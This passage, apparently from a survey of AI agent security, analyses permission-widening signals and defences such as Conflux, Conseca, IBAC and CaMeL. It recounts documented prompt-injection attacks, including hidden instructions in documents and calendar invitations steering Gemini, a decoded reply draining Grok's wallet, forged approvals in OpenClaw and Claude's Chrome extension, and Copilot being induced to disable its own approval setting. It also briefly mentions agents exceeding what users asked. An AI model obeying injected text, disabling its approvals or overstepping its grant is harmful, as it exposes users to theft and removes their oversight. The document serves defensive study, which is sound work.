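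Myers and colleagues extended the robustness requirement to programs that use endorsement. They treat an endorsed value as though it could be anything, and check whether the attacker gains any further control over what the program releases. In their example, a shop sells two pieces of information and doesn't mind which one a paying customer selects, so it can safely endorse the customer's choice. An invoice amount below the order price is similar if the user is content to pay any such amount, but an account number is not. Myers and colleagues also reject programs in which the attacker controls whether endorsement happens. By the same reasoning, an email should not supply both an account number and the grounds for trusting it.

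*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) notes that enforcing the standard definition of robust declassification requires forbidding endorsement, since endorsed data may safely influence later releases. Another problem in agents is that the language model may write the code that endorses a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of information flow in agents, offers two restricted forms of endorsement for such code but does not formally characterise what they achieve.

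*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) builds endorsement into an agent that operates a computer through its screen. One component works out the expected value using only trusted sources, without seeing the untrusted value. Ordinary code then checks whether the two match. For the invoice, the expected account, A, would come from the supplier record. An email naming A would pass and one naming B would fail, however persuasive its text. An attacker can make the check fail but cannot get a value of their choosing accepted.

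Seip and colleagues tested this on 78 tasks in which the attacker replaced a value the task needed with another of the same type, such as a lookalike email address. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded at least once in three runs on 43.6% of the tasks. None succeeded against the protected agent, which completed 50.9% of the tasks on average, compared with 53.4% for the unprotected one. Completion fell much more on ordinary tasks without attacks, from 90.9% to 50.5% on 99 web tasks and from 58.3% to 30.6% on 36 general computer tasks. Several of these tasks required the agent to act on information that no trusted source could confirm. For instance, the seller may be the only source on whether a laptop has a feature the user wants.

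The zero also depends on the sources used for comparison. Seip and colleagues accepted GitHub as a reference, even though outsiders publish there, because many tasks would otherwise have been impossible. A comparison can also reveal information. If the sender of an email can see whether the system accepted an account number, they learn whether it matches the stored one. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) defines a stricter property, transparent endorsement, under which secrets may not influence what a system endorses.

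### Checking everyone who influenced an action

So far, content has been either trusted or untrusted. Trust can also depend on the action, since a colleague might be trusted to update customer records but not to make payments. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) therefore tracks the individual principals behind each action. A principal is a user or another agent that can author information. Under the paper's definition, an action escalates privilege if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for that action when it runs, even if the principal meant no harm and wrote nothing that looked like an instruction.

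Conflux takes permissions from the organisation's existing access-control system. If X is the set of principals recorded as influencing an action, then

Permitted(X) = {a : every principal in X may perform a}

Adding a principal to X can only add a constraint, so if X ⊆ Y then Permitted(Y) ⊆ Permitted(X). An agent that reads someone else's document may therefore lose permissions but cannot gain any. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compare this to the low-water-mark rule, except that Conflux records who contributed instead of reducing everyone to a single level. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Although the report supplies only the new value, the agent may make the update only if Ben is also allowed to update customer records.

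Like David C's rule about dropping a model's privileges, Conflux's rule is too strict for the invoice because it would block every payment the email influenced, including the correct €4,200 to A. The agent could pay A before opening the email, using only the order and the supplier record, but it could not then check the invoice as the user asked. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt recommend such reordering where it works, but acknowledge that no acceptable plan exists when a single action must combine information from principals who are not all authorised for it. An explicit delegation to the supplier might help, but Conflux does not yet enable delegation at runtime.

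The rule is also too loose, because its baseline is everything the user may do, which is usually far more than the current task requires. A message from a colleague who may make payments can lead the agent to make an unwanted payment without any privilege escalation. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that authorship and permission records alone cannot determine which of several authorised actions completes the task, so some component still has to interpret the request.

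Their main theorem states that an action does not escalate privilege if five assumptions hold:

1. Every action with an external effect goes through Conflux, and runs only if all its checks permit it.
2. The provenance records identify every principal who influenced the action, including anyone who affected the choice of tool or recipient, and copying information does not remove its earlier authors.
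3. The software applies the permission rule correctly.
4. The action that runs is exactly the one Conflux checked, and the permissions have not changed in between.
5. The set of influencing principals is known and is not empty.

The proof starts from the second assumption, which guarantees that everyone who influenced the action is in the recorded set. By the first and third, the action ran only if everyone in that set was authorised, and by the fourth, this was still true of the same action when it ran. The fifth is needed because "every principal in X may perform a" is automatically true if X is empty, so an action with no recorded author would otherwise pass.

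Whether a permission can widen safely depends mostly on the assumptions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider accurate provenance the most contestable of these, and their experiments do not show that a working agent can satisfy it. They checked small formal models, and in their AgentDojo runs the agent only read data, so Conflux never had to stop a harmful action there.

### Why the text is not enough

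Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that even a very good model cannot always judge from the text alone, without provenance, whether to allow an action. In the invoice example, suppose an organisation lets a supplier change its own bank details but lets no other outsider change them. In one case, the supplier sends an email asking for its account to be changed to B. In the other, a thief who owns B sends an email with exactly the same text.

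The defence's input includes the user's request and whatever the model receives or produces, but no separate record of who wrote the email. This input is the same whether the supplier or the thief wrote it, so a deterministic defence must make the same decision in both cases. It will either wrongly allow the change when the email is from the thief or wrongly refuse it when the email is from the supplier.

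This argument shows that no such defence can both stop every unauthorised action and allow every authorised one. Deciding at random would not help. A defence that allows the change with probability q is wrong with probability q in the thief's case and 1 − q in the supplier's, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt present the argument as proof that such a defence cannot guarantee it will never allow an unauthorised action. Taken literally, that is too strong, since a defence that refused everything would meet the guarantee, as they recognise elsewhere in the paper.

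A more capable model faces the same limit because its input lacks the information it needs. Many real forgeries contain clues that a model may catch. For the others, the system needs evidence of authorship that the writer can't fake, such as a verified digital signature.

### When the provenance is wrong

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of recording provenance in 351 simulated cases of delegated work that used no language model. Recording only the person who made the request let all 48 vulnerable cases through, because it omitted other people who had written the information. Recording everyone who might have written the information stopped all 48, but it also refused 35 of the 208 tasks that could have been completed securely, because it included people who hadn't written any of it. Recording the authenticated authors stopped all 48 and refused none of the 208.

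Copying content can easily erase the record of who wrote it. Suppose a colleague in the accounts department pastes the forged invoice into a new document, and the system records only the colleague as the author. The colleague is allowed to make payments, so Conflux's permission rule allows a payment to B. The rule checks permission for a kind of action, and a separate policy must check the recipient and amount. An agent can lose provenance in the same way by saving an account number and reading it back later. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* forbids a system from treating a value as authorised just because it appears again in the agent's history.

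An attacker may also influence an agent without writing anything. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a compromised gateway that delivers one genuine message and suppresses another that conflicts with it. It might deliver a supplier's invoice but not the later email cancelling it. The provenance record would correctly list the supplier as the invoice's author but omit the gateway. The no-widening condition limits the damage, because withholding content can at most leave the agent with its baseline permissions. But the baseline has to be acceptable by itself. A developer who grants broad permissions and relies on later messages to narrow them gives the attacker a reason to block those messages.

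### Permitted steps that add up to something unwanted

G determines whether the agent may make each call, but the user may care about the calls' combined effect. After the agent pays €4,200 to A, the same payment is still in the baseline. If a reminder leads the agent to pay again, the supplier receives €8,400 through two individually permitted calls. *ToolFence* avoids this by giving permissions a budget, so a second identical transfer fails. More generally, the permitted set has to depend on what the agent has already done.

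*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists harm from combinations of authorised actions among the properties that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on simpler language-model systems. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of harm with a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. An agent using Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action was individually authorised. A guard that compared each action with the stated purpose reduced this only to 20 runs. A guard that tracked the total disclosed reduced it to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

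Some violations cannot be detected from the history of any single run. Pandey and colleagues consider an assistant that may tell others when the user is free, but may not let the reasons for the user's appointments affect which times it offers. In two runs, the user is free at the same times. The assistant offers 10 o'clock when the busy period is an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock when it is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but comparing the two runs shows that the confidential reason affected the choice.

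Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot detect any violation of this kind if it examines one run at a time and never blocks a compliant run. Violating the policy requires a difference between runs, so every run is compliant when considered alone, and the monitor therefore never blocks one.

Nine language models then reviewed the scheduling example one action at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked an action. Kimi-K2.6 blocked one in three trials, and also in one trial of a harmless version. When shown both runs together, eight models detected the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17. However, the example was constructed to show the gap, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak the reason in any of 80 trials of a similar task.

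To detect such leaks, a developer has to compare runs or accept false alarms. The developer can also prevent them by having the assistant choose times from a calendar that shows only when the user is free. The reasons the user is busy then cannot affect which times the assistant offers, but the assistant also cannot use those reasons for legitimate purposes.

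## Which documented cases show attackers abusing a signal that widens permissions?

Operating systems and hospital record systems widened permissions in response to signals long before AI agents did. In both, a sensible signal allowed far more access than the designers intended.

### Windows 7 and hospital records

Windows Vista ran programs with limited rights even when the user was an administrator, and it asked the user to approve any program that needed full administrative rights. Many users complained about the frequent prompts, so in Windows 7 Microsoft let many of its own programs gain those rights without one. Russinovich's *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, written on Microsoft's behalf, explains that a program typically qualified for this "auto-elevation" if Microsoft had signed it as part of Windows, stored it in a folder that ordinary programs could not change, and marked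 it for auto-elevation.

The signal was the program's identity, which showed who had written the program but not who was directing it. Other software on the user's account could make a trusted program, such as the file manager Explorer, act on its behalf and so gain the right to change protected files and settings. Russinovich acknowledged that malware could do this, but argued that it could also have obtained administrative rights under Vista, because a prompt doesn't show everything a program will load once the user approves it. He said the prompts were meant to make limited rights convenient enough for people to use, and that Microsoft had early on abandoned the idea of making them a security boundary.

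Microsoft excluded programs that could easily run other people's code, such as the command prompt, but left the rest of the mechanism in place. In I Started Something's *UAC in Windows 7 still broken* (2009), a blogger found this bewildering because Russinovich's article also presents prompts as a chance to refuse software the user doesn't trust. Ars Technica's *Windows 7 UAC flaws and how to fix them* describes a demonstration in which a program sent simulated keystrokes to Explorer and made it turn the prompts off altogether. Because Explorer was a trusted program, Windows allowed the change without asking the user to confirm it.

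Hospitals have a stronger reason to avoid refusing a request, because a refusal could harm a patient. Their record systems usually grant access by role, but staff can override the limits by declaring an emergency. According to *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, the override is named after breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm, and it lets everyone trained to respond to emergencies open confidential records, even without a medical reason.

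*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides and found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. A later article, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a study in Norway in which staff used the override to open about half of roughly 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users relied on it.

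These figures measure all use of the override, much of which may have been legitimate. Rostad and Edsberg could not tell how much was misuse, because the log was enormous and many entries gave a predefined or uninformative reason. Staff used the override for everyday work, so declaring an emergency no longer distinguished real emergencies from routine access, even without an outsider forging anything. Rostad and Edsberg proposed studying the informative reasons and finding ways to meet those needs through ordinary access, so that staff would need the override less often.

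### Four ways a signal can fail

Cases involving AI agents show four kinds of failure, each of which could affect the invoice task:

- A forged signal: a script generates the click that approves a payment, and the system accepts it as the user's.
- A real signal stretched too far: the user approves one payment, and the system treats this as approval to pay every invoice from the same supplier.
- A signal with a mislabelled author: the system records text from the supplier's email as a message from the user.
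- A changed permission setting: someone switches the agent from asking before each payment to paying without asking.

Most of these failures can give an attacker new permissions even when the system satisfies the no-widening condition, G(u, c) ⊆ G(u, ∅). The condition assumes that the request u came from the user and that trusted records stay fixed. A forged or mislabelled signal puts the attacker's wishes into u, and a changed setting alters a trusted record.

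A stretched signal can cause trouble if the system reads too much into the user's request from the start, so that the baseline G(u, ∅) already exceeds what the user authorised. It can also cause trouble if untrusted content determines what the user's words mean. Only the second case violates the condition.

### Real signals stretched too far

Google's assistant Gemini can save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. It generally avoids calling sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it processes untrusted content. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* that this protection could fail as soon as the user sent another message. A document that the user had asked Gemini to summarise could contain hidden instructions to save false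 memories when the user later sent an ordinary reply. Gemini then treated that reply as consent to save them.

The reply came from the user, but it authorised Gemini to save memories only because the document's author had set it up to do so. The false memories lasted into later conversations, although Gemini displayed a notice when it saved them. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask for explicit confirmation before saving a memory, and before any sensitive tool call once a conversation contains untrusted content.

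In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) applied similar delays to a wider range of tools. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, using only their own accounts. An attacker would need the victim's email address and, to use invitations, the victim's calendar settings would have to accept the sender.

Google had divided Gemini into separate agents for the calendar, home devices and other services. Only a central model, the orchestrator, could start these agents, so a calendar agent that read a malicious invitation could not start the home agent. But the calendar agent passed its output to the orchestrator, which could start the home agent. When the user later thanked Gemini for reading out their events, the orchestrator opened the windows or switched on the boiler. In other tests, Gemini joined a Zoom call that streamed video of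 the user, or sent the titles of their meetings to an outside server.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risks, although their list places 10 of 14 scenarios, or 71%, in that range. The ratings are based on their judgements of how harmful and how easy each attack would be, not on how often attacks succeeded. They adapted the rating method from a car-security standard. One of the ten scenarios is a self-spreading version of the email theft, which they say attackers could build.

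Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives deleting a calendar event as an example of an action that may require confirmation. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a set of countermeasures would reduce every risk to medium or lower, but they rescored the attacks without repeating them. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Gavish describes a central policy engine that now controls confirmations and limits which tool calls may follow one another. He writes that no one-time fix will solve prompt injection.

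Approvals can also cover too much because of how a developer words or stores them. When a user started Claude Code in a new folder, it asked whether they trusted the files there. Answering yes also allowed Claude Code to execute files in the folder without asking again. Anthropic acknowledged in the advisory GitLab lists as *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* that the question did not properly explain what a yes would permit, and it reworded the question.

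OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its user's computer, had a related flaw. Averlon's *CVE-2026-32978* describes the flaw, which affected versions before 2026.3.11 and is listed under that number in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. For some kinds of script, OpenClaw tied the user's approval to the command but not to the contents of the file it ran. An attacker who could change the file after the user approved it could therefore have the new code run under the old approval.

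In another OpenClaw flaw, described in GitLab's *GHSA-wv26-j37q-2g7p* (2026), a Slack user whom the operator had allowed to approve commands could also approve actions by plugins, which are add-on programs. The approval was genuine, but the user had no authority over plugins.

### Signals with a mislabelled author

Anthropic's extension for the Chrome browser lets Claude read pages and fill in forms for the user. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that the extension accepted messages from a broad group of Anthropic's web addresses. Outsiders who could run code at one of these addresses could send Claude instructions, which the extension treated as if the user had typed them. The security company Koi reported the flaw in December 2025, and Anthropic fixed it in January 2026 by checking the exact origin of each message.

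*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents can lose track of who wrote a piece of text, so that permission reviewers mistake outside content for the user's authorisation.

A similar mistake about authorship led to a theft on 4 May 2026. Bankr's bot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that users request in posts on the social network X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. xAI's chatbot Grok has an X account, so it had a wallet. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), Grok decoded a stranger's message in a public reply, and the decoded text was an order to Bankr's bot. The bot sent the stranger 3 billion tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, from Grok's wallet.

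Bankr correctly identified Grok's account as the one that posted the order, but it treated that account as the party that had chosen to make the payment. This is the same error as in the earlier example of the colleague who pastes a forged invoice into a new document.

The attacker may also have supplied a second signal. Before the theft, Grok's wallet held a membership token that reportedly increased what the wallet could transfer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) records reports that the attacker had sent it. If so, Bankr treated the token as evidence of what the wallet's holder was entitled to do, even though someone else could put it in the wallet. This part is less certain than the transfer itself, which appears on a public blockchain. CryptoSlate pieced together the rest largely from posts on X, and the attacker's original message is gone.

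Bankr's developer said 80% of the money had been returned. An earlier version of the bot had ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left out the block when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger one. They also pointed wallet owners to existing controls, such as a setting that stops the bot from acting on X replies. Blocking Grok prevents the known attack, but attackers could use another chatbot in the same way if it has a wallet and answers strangers in public. CryptoSlate recommends that code outside the language model check the recipient and amount, which would help no matter which account posted the order.

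### Forged signals

OpenClaw can hold a command until someone on a list of approvers accepts it. According to OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026), OpenClaw did not check that list when an approval arrived as a text message on Discord, so people who were not on the list could approve commands that would run on the user's computer. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-41303* lists 2026.3.28 as the first fixed version.

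Another OpenClaw flaw closely resembles the confused deputy at Tymshare. Some programs connected to OpenClaw had permission to send messages but not to approve commands. OpenClaw refused their direct requests to approve commands. But GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) explains that when the same request arrived as a chat message, OpenClaw passed it to an internal component with higher privileges, which used its own authority to approve a command the sender had chosen. The repaired version requires the sender to have permission to approve commands, according to Miggo's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h*.

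SecurityWeek reports that the security company LayerX faked user consent to Claude's actions in Anthropic's Chrome extension by using a second extension that had no special permissions. The second extension could also alter what Claude saw on the page. In May 2026, Anthropic limited outside callers to a fixed set of tasks.

Manifold Security then showed that another extension could still start those tasks with a simulated click. Browsers mark clicks that come from a script, but TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports that Claude's extension did not check for the mark. Unlike clickjacking, this attack needed no click from the user. The nine available tasks included reading the user's Gmail and checking their calendar.

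The severity of the attack depended on the user's settings. By default, Claude asks for approval before it acts, so a forged click could start a task, but the user still had to approve it. Manifold's finding received a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting and 9.6 if the user had let Claude act without asking. In both cases, the attacker needed a malicious extension that could already run code on Claude's website. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the flaw was still present in the current version.

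### Changed permission settings

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a setting that determined whether it needed approval to run commands. Cybersecurity News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability* explains that Copilot could edit the project file that stored this setting. The flaw, CVE-2025-53773, let an attacker use text that Copilot read to get it to turn off approvals and then run commands on the developer's computer.

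STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists an official fix for the flaw and a severity of 7.8 out of 10, and notes that Microsoft knew of no exploitation and considered exploitation less likely. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, Microsoft classifies the flaw as command injection, a broad category for untrusted text that ends up in a command. A search of the catalogue for attacks on permission settings could easily miss it, so a count based on these categories would probably be too low.

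A Claude Code flaw from March 2026 produced a similar result without deceiving a language model. Claude Code can take its permission mode from a settings file included in a code repository. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) explains that Claude Code read this file before deciding whether to ask if the user trusted the repository. The repository's author could therefore select a mode that bypassed permission checks and prevented the question from appearing. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53.

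The Dutch cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NL, classifies the flaw as "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision" in its entry *CVE-2026-33068*. Answering yes to the trust question was a form of endorsement, because it would let the repository's contents affect what Claude Code did. This design broke Myers and colleagues' rule that an attacker must not control whether endorsement happens. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026).

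### Attacks that leave the permissions unchanged

Many attacks on agents are ordinary prompt injection against an agent with standing permissions and do not target intent inference. An attack is of this kind if the system would still have allowed the harmful call had the attacker influenced only the agent.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reports that Claude Code had too broad a list of commands it could run without asking. An attacker who got untrusted content into its input could make it read a file and send the contents over the network. The attacker did not need to change the list or imitate the user, because the commands were already allowed. Hossen's agents also had access before any attack, since their browsers were already signed in as the user.

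The calendar study contains both kinds of attack. Making Gemini read out abuse or recommend an investment required no new permission, and deleting an event used a tool the calendar agent already had. The attacks on home devices come closer to targeting the inference because they used the user's thanks to get past a barrier between agents, although the assistant as a whole already had access to those devices. The memory attack is a clearer case. Gemini withheld the memory tool while reading the document, then made it available because it misinterpreted the user's reply.

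The table separates the main cases by the kind of evidence and by what happened to the permissions.

| Case | Evidence | What happened to the permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Bankr theft | Attack in the wild | Bot took Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's holder |
| Gemini's memory | Demonstration | Model misread the user's reply |
| Calendar invitations | Demonstration | Mostly unchanged |
| Windows auto-elevation | Demonstration | Windows trusted the program's identity |
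| Claude in Chrome | Demonstrations | Extension accepted false messages, approvals and clicks |
| OpenClaw approvals | Reported flaws | Approval checks accepted the wrong person or file |
| CVE-2025-53773 | Reported flaw | Agent changed its own setting |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Reported flaw | Repository chose the setting |
| CVE-2025-55284 | Reported flaw | Unchanged |
| Hospital override | Use without an outside attacker | Staff declared an emergency |

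Only the Bankr case involved a known theft. The lack of reported exploitation elsewhere is weak evidence of safety, because a user may not notice when an agent fails to ask a question. Hospital staff have also exceeded their intended access without an outside attacker, and in incidents inside Anthropic, agents went further than their users had asked.

Most of the flaws from 2026 were in conventional software that accepted the wrong evidence of consent, and its developers could fix them with a conventional check. There is much less documented evidence of attackers misleading a language model about what the user wants. The clearest examples here are the Gemini memory attack and He and colleagues' tests of permission reviewers, and both are demonstrations. The evidence may be limited partly because companies only recently began to let models make such decisions.

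This distinction affects which fix works. A shorter list of allowed commands prevents the attack in CVE-2025-55284, but it would not have helped against OpenClaw's forged approvals, which could authorise commands that were not on any list. CVE-2025-53773 needs both kinds of fix, because the attacker used ordinary prompt injection and a standing permission to edit project files to remove the need for approval. Developers should therefore treat permission to edit a settings file as permission to do everything the settings can unlock.

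## Does it help to fix permissions before the agent reads untrusted content?

A system can keep outsiders from misleading its intent inference by finishing the inference before the agent reads anything they wrote. A policy generator such as Conseca's writes the rules from the user's request and trusted context, and the rules stay the same until the task ends. An email can't add a permission because the system set the permissions before the agent opened it. In the earlier notation, G(u, c) is the same for every c, so the design satisfies noninterference.

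This guarantee means only that untrusted content cannot influence the rules. The rules are right only if G(u, ∅) lies within U, the set of calls the user has authorised, and the generator has to meet that condition with less information than the agent will have later.

### An air gap for personal data

Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) first applied this kind of isolation to data in *AirGapAgent*. Their agent answers an outsider's questions on the user's behalf, such as when it books a restaurant table. It may give the restaurant the user's phone number but not their medical history, which it could share with a doctor. An outsider can exploit this by inventing circumstances that would justify the disclosure, an attack Bagdasarian and colleagues call context hijacking. The attack works because the same model reads the outsider's question and decides what the user would want to share.

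An agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% when an outsider's question contained misleading context. AirGapAgent uses two models. The first reads the user's task and personal data, but never the outsider's question, and selects the data that the task needs. The second responds to the outsider using only that selection. Under the same attack, this design protected 97% of the data. An attacker who completely fools the second model gets at most what the first one selected, so the remaining losses depend on how accurately the first model identified the data the task needs.

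The test was simpler than real use. It covered eight kinds of task and 20 synthetic users, and the outsider asked one question at a time. Each user had 26 pieces of information, all labelled, unlike the contents of a real mailbox. The first model can also select too little information, for example when a doctor needs to know something about the user's lifestyle that the task didn't mention. AirGapAgent then passes the request to the user, who can release that one item.

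### Conseca's rules for urgent email

Tsai and Bagdasarian extended the isolation from data to actions in Conseca. Their urgent-email example, summarised earlier, shows how precise the generated rules are. For a user called Alice, they are:

| Tool | Permitted | Conditions | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Yes | Sender contains "alice", recipient contains "@work.com", subject contains "urgent" | The task requires urgent replies to people at work |
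| Delete email | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

The subject-line condition does little to restrict a misled agent, because the agent writes the subject line and can add "urgent" to any message. The recipient condition is more useful because it is meant to keep mail within the company. But Conseca writes conditions as regular expressions (patterns for matching text), and this one looks for "@work.com" anywhere in the address. It would also accept an address at a longer domain that begins with "work.com". Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a simpler rule language could avoid the complexity of regular expressions.

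In the 20-task test described earlier, the agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca, almost the same as the 12.2 it completed under the permissive policy, which forbade only deletion. Both policies blocked some steps that the tasks did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the simple agent often failed to find another way.

Unlike the permissive policy, Conseca also blocked inappropriate forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The evidence for its security is weak because it comes from one planted email.

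### Which context to trust

A generator with more context can write narrower rules. If the context includes the address of Alice's team, the generator can permit mail to that address alone instead of to everyone at the company. But if an outsider can influence any of that context, they have a way to affect the rules.

Conseca leaves the developer to decide which data to trust. The prototype trusts email addresses and the names of files and folders. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that an email address is long enough to contain instructions, and suggest that a developer might trust only addresses from a monitored domain.

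File names carry a similar risk. One of the 20 test tasks asks the agent to copy email attachments into folders in the user's home directory. The sender chooses an attachment's name, so if the agent keeps that name, the policy generator would read a stranger's text as trusted context for the user's next request. The record of who wrote the text is lost, as it is when a colleague pastes a forged invoice into a new document.

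Intent-based access control (IBAC), whose strict and permissive settings were compared in the first section, trusts less input. A pseudonymous poster, ERROR_0x06, shared the proposal, *Intent-Based Access Control (IBAC)*, online in March 2026. According to *Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn’t*, its generator reads only the user's message and address book. Its developers excluded recent files, calendar entries and past conversations because an outsider may have influenced them.

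If the user says "Email Bob the summary", IBAC looks up Bob's address in the user's address book before the agent reads any documents, and permits mail only to that address. A document that later gives a different address for Bob can't change the permission. This protection depends on who can edit the address book. If the user's mail program adds senders automatically, a stranger could email the user under Bob's name and have their own address saved as his.

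Writing the permissions takes one extra model call of about 5.5 seconds, and each later check takes about 9 milliseconds. Developers can also forbid some operations, such as running shell commands, and these prohibitions override any permission the generator grants by mistake.

In the strict setting, the agent finished only a third of the tasks without human approval. The post attributes all 16 failures to missing prerequisites, such as permission to search for a file, and estimates that about 80% of tasks would succeed if users approved these prerequisites. Sixteen failures among the 40 test tasks would leave 60% completed, not a third, so these figures must count different things. The estimate also assumes that users would approve the harmless requests, but a misled agent could trigger the same kind of prompt for a harmful one.

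### CaMeL fixes the program as well

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, settles the agent's whole plan before the agent reads untrusted content. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool documentation, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted content but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and stores the extracted values in variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.

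*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. In the invoice task, the program might read the email, have the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, look up the order, and pay if the amounts match. An instruction in the email to forward the inbox would have no effect, because the program contains no forwarding step. But if the email contained a forged account number, the program would use it in the payment.

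CaMeL addresses this second problem by attaching labels, which it calls capabilities, to values. In Hardy's solution, capabilities are instead references that carry a right to use something. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's labels record where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies, written as Python functions, that examine the arguments and their labels and allow or deny the call. A payment policy could reject any account number from an email and accept one from the supplier record.

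Foerster and colleagues note that writing these policies takes expertise and that no method exists for deriving them automatically. So although CaMeL derives the program from the user's request, someone still has to write the rules that would catch the forged account.

The IBAC post gives CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 77%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later tested CaMeL in systems where one agent coordinates several others, using an adapted version of AgentDojo with 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it. CaMeL reduced the rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The attacks came from the benchmark and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker may succeed more often.

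The remaining attacks all succeeded because each agent treated messages from the coordinating agent as its user's request. When the coordinator copied text from a web page into a message, the receiving agent's planner took that text as the request and wrote a program to carry it out. Fixing the plan before reading untrusted content did not prevent these attacks, because the request used to make the plan already contained untrusted text.

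Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the receiving planner never sees the data. No attack succeeded against this version. They also proved that protecting each agent separately can't protect a system with several agents and an untrusted tool if users can ask for tasks that pass any tool's result into another agent's instructions.

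### The cost of planning blind

CaMeL's security makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, though by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating instructions from data lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. In some failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones, and the coordinator's program continued as if the data were correct.

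Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner can't predict what the screen will show. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write alternative steps for situations it could anticipate, such as a pop-up covering the page. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo.

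Foerster and colleagues tested this version on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. An unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the tasks that the benchmark could grade automatically. The protected agent solved 31 of those on its first attempt and 62 when allowed five. Their claim that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance is based on the five-attempt result. Achieving that in practice requires a way to recognise which attempt succeeded, so the first-attempt figure, 28%, is a better guide to a single run.

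### When a model chooses the rules

Neither group of CaMeL researchers used data policies in their tests, so the results provide little evidence of how well anyone could write such policies. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) studied the policies directly in *Only What You've Signed Up For* by keeping the enforcement the same and varying who wrote the rules.

The CoDA system works with diffusion language models, which produce a whole draft and improve it over many steps instead of writing one word after another. At each step, CoDA finds the tool names and sensitive arguments in the draft, such as the recipient of a payment, and removes options that the policy forbids. The model then revises the rest of the draft to fit. In tests on Slack tasks under attack, the agent completed 66.7% of the tasks with this method but only 35.5% when CoDA applied the same policies once, at the last step. Attack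 success rates were similar, at 0% and 1.6%.

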